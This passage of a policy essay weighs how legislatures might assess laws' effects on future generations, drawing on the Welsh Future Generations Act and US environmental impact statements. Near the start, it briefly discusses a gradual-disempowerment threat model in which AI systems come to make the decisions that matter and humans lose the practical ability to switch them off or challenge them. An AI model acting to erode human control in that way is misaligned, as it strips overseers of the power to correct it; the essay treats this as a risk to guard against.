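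This would be an absurd result for a safety assessment. One reply is that people can have a claim against being killed even if the same law led to their birth. A drafter can avoid the argument by requiring the author to compare how many people would die in such accidents under the bill and under the alternative, whoever they turned out to be. That comparison doesn't require a view about people who are never born, because everyone counted exists at the time of the accident.

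### Thompson's test

Thompson's narrower test works well on the invented bill, though he did not apply it to AI. The main issue is whether future citizens could still reverse the bill's effects.

They could reverse the licensing rules by repealing them. They could also repeal the part about electricity, but by 2126 there might be nobody alive who knew how to run the grid by hand. In that case, Parliament would have the legal power to switch off the AI system but no practical way to do it. The government would have to justify that restriction, and reserve crews, if they are affordable, are a less restrictive alternative. The test leads to the same amendment as the calculation, without requiring a discount rate or a theory about the unborn.

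*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a much more general version of this loss, in which people still vote and representatives still pass laws, but AI systems make the decisions that matter and humans lose the skill to challenge them. The paper is short and speculative and relies on a simulation, so its timetable of a few decades deserves little weight. But it shows why an author applying Thompson's test should look at practical control as well as legal powers.

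The test could still miss the deaths themselves, as it could for a pandemic that left parliament sitting.

### Can anyone forecast this far ahead?

Critics of John and MacAskill object that experts have been badly wrong about the long term before. In the twentieth century many feared that population growth would exhaust the food supply, and those fears encouraged coercive sterilisation and population control in India and China. In the 1970s experts expected oil production to peak by the 1990s, but new technology made more oil accessible. A government research institute at the time might have advised stockpiling foreign oil, which the critics think would have made heating and transport unaffordable for the poor. Officials would have done better to trust vaguely in human ingenuity than to rely on the forecasts.

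Defenders reply that the population forecasts were reasonable at the time, and that new varieties of wheat and rice averted famine. That may overstate the role of luck, since MacAskill said on the podcast that similar agricultural advances came soon after. The older reasoning was also mistaken. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), a post on a history blog, explains that Thomas Malthus saw rapid growth at the start of Britain's demographic transition, when death rates fall before birth rates do, and assumed it was permanent. World population will probably peak later this century at around 10.5 billion.

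John and MacAskill's rule excludes a distant effect only when there is no reason to think the policy makes it more likely. In 1970 there was a reason to think famine was more likely without population control, so a statement would have had to include these forecasts. The critics are right that the rule does not separate good reasons from bad ones.

However, a statement can include an effect without giving it much weight. A statement on sterilisation would also have had to record the harm to the people sterilised, which was certain and immediate. An author should use the record of failed predictions to lower the estimated probability of any disaster that people have decades to prevent. For the grid, the estimate should allow for the likelihood that engineers will find a better way to restart it before 2126.

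The rule is more useful for removing pure speculation. The bill might change who is born and so produce a tyrant, but not passing it might do the same, and nobody has any reason to think one more likely than the other. The author can therefore leave out the tyrant, but the loss of the crews stays in because it could cause deaths in an identifiable way.

Past success is also weaker evidence about extinction than about food or oil. A government that was wrong about oil could change its policy the next year, but Bliss points out that humanity has no experience of events that would end it and cannot learn from them by trial and error.

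This suggests judging a precaution partly by the harm it would do if the forecast were wrong. If the grid never fails, the state will have wasted some salaries on reserve crews, whom a later parliament can dismiss. But the people whom governments sterilised could not get their fertility back when the predicted famine did not happen.

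## Checking and enforcing statements: the record so far

No legislature appears to require posterity impact statements of the kind John and MacAskill proposed, so the best evidence on how they would work comes from similar duties. For ten years, Wales has required public bodies to consider future generations, and American agencies have written environmental impact statements for more than fifty years.

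### The Welsh duty

The Welsh duty comes from the National Assembly for Wales' *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*, the model for Lord Bird's bill. The Act requires each public body to set "well-being objectives" that maximise its contribution to seven national goals, and to take all reasonable steps to meet them. The goals cover prosperity, resilience, health, equality, cohesive communities, culture and the Welsh language, and global responsibility. According to Minnis's *The Well-being of Future Generations Act* (2026), the Act applies to 55 bodies, including the Welsh ministers, local councils and health boards.

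The bodies must also follow five "ways of working". They have to balance short-term needs against long-term ones, try to prevent problems, consider how their objectives affect other goals and other bodies, collaborate, and involve the people concerned.

The Auditor General for Wales must examine each public body covered by the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 at least once per electoral cycle. The Future Generations Commissioner can also review a body under section 20 of the Act, demand information and publish recommendations. The body must take all reasonable steps to follow the recommendations unless it is satisfied that there is good reason not to or decides on another course of action. If it doesn't follow a recommendation, it must publish its reasons.

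This duty requires ministers to consider future generations, but not to write down how a particular bill would affect them. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Monitoring and Assessing* confirms that the duty carries "no legal requirement to undertake an impact assessment", although the Commissioner encourages one. Wales is therefore a precedent for a duty to future generations, but not for a compulsory statement.

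*Acts of the Senedd*, a part of the Government of Wales Act 2006, requires the Senedd (the Welsh parliament) to have rules that make the person in charge of a bill publish an assessment of its effect on the justice system. A drafter could copy that clause and replace "the justice system" with "future generations".

The Welsh Government assesses some bills against the five ways of working. Its *Senedd Cymru (Members and Elections) Bill integrated impact assessment* covers a bill to reform the Senedd. The discussion of the long term begins with benefits, such as the Senedd's greater capacity to make laws and hold the government to account. Thompson would have approved of the subject, but the government was assessing its own bill. The Wales Centre for Public Policy, which reviewed the government's impact assessments at the First Minister's request, mentions the cynical view that they are "post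 hoc rationalisations" of decisions already made. It adds that a good assessment can still shape a policy and help others scrutinise it.

### What changed in Wales

Audit Wales' *No time to lose* (2025) found that the Act was changing conversations and influencing longer-term plans, but was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". Most bodies had put their well-being objectives into their main corporate strategy, but others, especially in the health service, had objectives with no apparent connection to their daily work. Only two of four new regional committees published objectives by the legal deadline, and some of the people involved seemed unaware that they had to.

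The Commissioner's office reports more success. According to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can* (2026), 50 public bodies responded to the 50 recommendations in his 2025 report, adopting 22% of them and accepting another 30%. One concrete result is that all 13 of the local boards that bring public services together are now working on climate risk assessments, up from half before the 2025 report. But the office is describing its own influence, and a body can accept a recommendation without acting on it.

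The same briefing reports that healthy life expectancy has declined and that many national goals are off track. Wales also went through Brexit, a pandemic and a sharp rise in the cost of living, and nobody knows how it would have done without the Act, so these results don't prove that the Act failed. A posterity impact statement would be easier to evaluate, because one could compare a bill before and after its sponsor wrote the statement.

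The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future* (2026) reviewed the Act's first decade and called progress mixed. Some witnesses described box-ticking, and the Institute of Welsh Affairs warned of "future-generations washing", in which a body adopts the Act's vocabulary without changing what it does. The committee wants the new Welsh Government to review the Act and produce draft findings by June 2027. Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, promised a review in its manifesto.

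### The Welsh courts and the Commissioner

In 2019 campaigners tried to use the Act to stop Neath Port Talbot council from closing a secondary school. The High Court refused to let the case proceed, according to 11KBW (2019), the barristers' chambers that represented the council. The judge called the Act's central duty "deliberately vague, general and aspirational" and said judicial review was the wrong way to enforce it, according to the BBC's *Law to protect future generations in Wales 'useless'*. She added that the closure was consistent with the council's own well-being objectives in any case. Public bodies that set their own objectives therefore largely determine the standard a court would hold them to.

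Some of the Act may still be enforceable. Caer Smyth, a legal scholar at Cardiff University, told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that a court could probably check whether a body had taken the five ways of working into account. The court would review the procedure but not the merits of the decision.

The Commissioner's strongest power is the section 20 review. The first Commissioner, Sophie Howe, used it twice, and her successor, Derek Walker, has not used it. Howe said the threat of a review sometimes produced action. But reviews are expensive, and Walker says new accounting rules prevent him from saving up for them. His office receives about £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion.

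The committee heard roughly equal support for tougher enforcement and for the present system of encouragement. It recommended that the government consider letting the Commissioner start legal challenges. The previous Welsh Government called the lack of individual legal rights an "intentional policy choice" and saw no need for more enforcement.

### Did the Act cancel a road?

Critics of Lord Bird's bill fear the opposite problem, that it would block too much. They argue that environmental assessments have already given objectors a veto over railways, power lines and housing that would have benefited later generations. Their main Welsh example is a cancelled road whose expected benefits were 2.2 times its costs.

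The road was the M4 relief road, a motorway around Newport. First Minister Mark Drakeford rejected it in June 2019, against the advice of the inspector who had run the public inquiry. He said it would cost too much, given the government's other priorities, and would damage the Gwent Levels, a protected wetland. He added that he would have rejected it on environmental grounds even if the money had been available.

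The critics overstate the Act's role when they say it led to the cancellation. The Act may well have contributed, since opponents of the road relied on it and Howe argued against the scheme. It could have encouraged Drakeford to give the wetland more weight than the inspector did. But no court or commissioner forced him to cancel the road, and a minister with a limited capital budget has to turn down some projects whose benefits exceed their costs.

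The episode does reveal a weakness in the Act, which gives no method for comparing a road that future people would use with a wetland they would inherit. A posterity impact statement would at least have required the government to describe both effects and explain how much weight it gave each.

### Catastrophic risk in Wales

In 2018 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research institute at Cambridge, observed that global catastrophic and existential risks did not seem to be considered under the Act. Walker has since taken up AI, but his strategy places it with food in a mission on the economy. Khub's *Future Generations Commissioner for Wales* (2024), a summary of that part of the strategy, discusses better public services, human rights, fairness and the shortage of digital skills, which are sensible concerns for a small country but not the risks the Centre had in mind.

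The Welsh Government says the Act makes its approach to AI "unique". Its *AI plan for Wales integrated impact assessment* describes a potential £10 billion of investment and thousands of jobs, including some at a former Ford engine plant. A posterity impact statement would have to consider the chance of a catastrophe as well as the jobs. The seven Welsh goals do not clearly require this, so a general duty to future generations does not replace a specific question about extinction.

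### American statements on legislation

The US National Environmental Policy Act is a closer precedent because it requires federal agencies to write impact statements on their own proposals for legislation. Agencies seldom write them, and when they do, it is usually because they are asking Congress to set aside land for military training. The best-known of these statements is the Interior Department's 1987 study of oil drilling in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge. The Supreme Court narrowed the duty in *Andrus v. Sierra Club* (1979) by holding that an agency's budget request is not a proposal for legislation.

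*Public Citizen v. USTR* (1993) shows why courts have rarely enforced the rest. Three campaign groups sued the US Trade Representative for failing to write a statement on the North American Free Trade Agreement. They won in the trial court but lost on appeal. The environmental statute gives nobody a right to sue, so challengers must rely on a general law that lets courts review an agency's final action. Here the final action was submitting the agreement to Congress, which the President would do. The President is not an agency, so the court had nothing to review.

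The appeal court said that the duty could still apply where an agency sends a proposal to Congress itself. But presidents tend to submit the most important proposals in their own names, so courts are least able to enforce the duty for those proposals. The duty doesn't cover the three federal AI proposals of December 2026, since they came from members of Congress.

### Delay and its benefits

Statements on projects are far more common, and they have been slow to produce. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the system, reported in 2020 that statements took an average of four and a half years and ran to an average of 661 pages. The median time fell to a little over two years for statements finished in 2024, after Congress set limits of two years and 150 pages.

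Lawsuits add to the delay even when they fail. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours faster permitting, examined appeals from 2013 to 2022 in *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024). Agencies won about 80% of them, but the cases ended an average of 4.2 years after the reviews were published. An objector can therefore lose in court and still make a project too late or too expensive to build. This is good evidence for the critics' complaint about vetoes. The threat of a lawsuit also gives agencies a reason to write very long reviews, since a judge is more likely to fault an omission than an excess.

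There is less evidence that statements improve decisions. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in 2014 that agencies kept little data on what the reviews cost and that most evidence of their benefits was qualitative. Some individual cases are striking. In 1992 Energy Secretary James Watkins told Congress that an environmental review had kept him from choosing the wrong technology for a reactor to make tritium, a material used in nuclear weapons. "Thank God for NEPA," he said. One case does not establish an average effect, but by his account the review did what a posterity impact statement is supposed to do, which is to give a decision-maker under pressure time to find a mistake before it becomes expensive.

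In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to interfere less with agencies' environmental impact statements. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. The agency reviewing the railway had written a statement of more than 3,600 pages, and a lower court rejected it for saying too little about the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that decision, holding that courts owe agencies substantial deference and that an agency need not study the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place.

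This should reduce delay, but a posterity impact statement could not work under the same rule. Most of an AI law's effects come from what other people do later, such as the models companies build under its licences. If a sponsor could treat those models as separate projects, little would be left to assess. A drafter who borrows from the American statute therefore needs to specify that later actions by third parties count when the law makes them more likely.

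### Volunteers, scorecards and commissioners

In the UK, a volunteer project called Future Check has begun reviewing bills before Parliament for their effects on future generations, without a law requiring it. The reviews do not depend on the honesty of a bill's sponsor, but the sponsor can ignore them.

Portugal has a more formal method, an assessment of intergenerational fairness that a charity, the Gulbenkian Foundation, developed with the School of International Futures in 2021. Assessors consider, among other things, whether a policy would disadvantage people because of when they were born, or restrict the choices of future generations. The second question is very close to Thompson's test. But the method is voluntary, so a government that expects a bad result need not use it.

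The European Union has a commissioner for intergenerational fairness, but its older system for checking ordinary impact assessments is more useful to a drafter. Since 2015, a Regulatory Scrutiny Board has reviewed the European Commission's assessments before the Commission adopts the proposals, while they can still be changed. If the Board gives a negative opinion, officials normally have to revise the assessment and resubmit it. The Board's weakness is that it is part of the Commission, which can override it for political reasons.

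In 2001 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, opened an internal office for a commissioner for future generations, who could demand time to prepare an opinion on a bill. The Knesset let the post lapse after one term. Two academics told the Welsh Senedd's Equality and Social Justice Committee that this power to delay legislation led to the office's end, and cited the case as a warning against making commissioners too strong.

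Hungary had a similar office from 2008, with powers to investigate and to intervene against environmentally harmful decisions. At the start of 2012 it became a weaker deputy's post under a general ombudsman. But the government was also rewriting the whole constitution and merging other specialist ombudsmen, so the office's strength may not have been the reason for the change. The two cases show that a parliament can easily remove such an office if few voters would miss it, but they are too few to show that strong offices are always short-lived.

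Most surviving institutions of this sort are weaker. Averchenkova and colleagues find that they rely mainly on advocacy, reporting and bringing people together, and seldom have binding authority. They recommend giving such institutions clear mandates, legal protection and independence, and conclude that no single reform can overcome short-termism.

### Who should enforce the duty

Courts can easily check that a statement exists, but they are poorly placed to judge its forecasts. The American experience suggests that courts that review a statement's content will either defer to its author or encourage the author to write thousands of pages. In the UK, the Bill of Rights of 1689 also prevents courts from questioning proceedings in Parliament, so a judge could not easily hold up a bill because its statement was poor.

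A specialist agency could employ forecasters and ask for corrections before the vote. The main danger is that it would depend on the people it criticises. Ministers appoint the Welsh Commissioner and set his budget, and the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee suggests giving both powers to the Senedd. That would help against a hostile government, but Israel's commissioner worked within parliament and still lost the post. Legislators have less reason to abolish an agency that can criticise a bill but cannot stop it.

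Public scrutiny is the hardest check to abolish, but the public may take little interest. Nearly 350 people took part in the Senedd committee's public engagement, and few of them knew much about the Welsh Act. Statements on AI laws would probably attract more attention than a health board's objectives, because companies and campaigners on each side would search them for mistakes.

The best arrangement is probably to give an independent agency perhaps four weeks for its review and to require the sponsor to reply before the main debate. The legislature's presiding officer could enforce the rule without a judge by refusing to schedule that debate until the sponsor had published a statement. If the agency missed its deadline, the debate would go ahead. This would limit the veto that critics fear, but it would also let a government weaken the check by understaffing the agency.

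### Signs of a working statement

An agency could still approve a useless document, and a sponsor could still produce one that looks thorough. A reader can look for several signs that a statement did some work:

- **The bill changed.** Compare the first draft of the bill with the version that reached the vote. If the statement identified a danger and the sponsor added a safeguard, it has probably earned its cost. If the sponsor finished the bill before anyone began the statement, the conclusions probably came first too.
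- **It contains something awkward for the sponsor.** Almost every serious law on a catastrophic technology has some bad long-term effect. A statement that lists only benefits is advertising.
- **Somebody could prove it wrong.** A promise to "support resilience" can never fail. A forecast that at least four companies will hold licences in 2031 can, and a later legislature can learn from it.
- **The alternatives are realistic.** A sponsor can make any bill look good beside a ban on all computers. The comparison should include the option that the bill's most sensible opponents prefer.
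- **The sponsor answered the critics.** Look for the independent review and the reply to its main objection. A reply that only restates the bill's aims is a bad sign.

The record across many bills is more informative than any single statement. If a government publishes 50 statements and all of them conclude that its bills are good for posterity, it is probably writing them to defend decisions it has already made. Length is a poor measure of a statement's quality, because a sponsor can always add pages.
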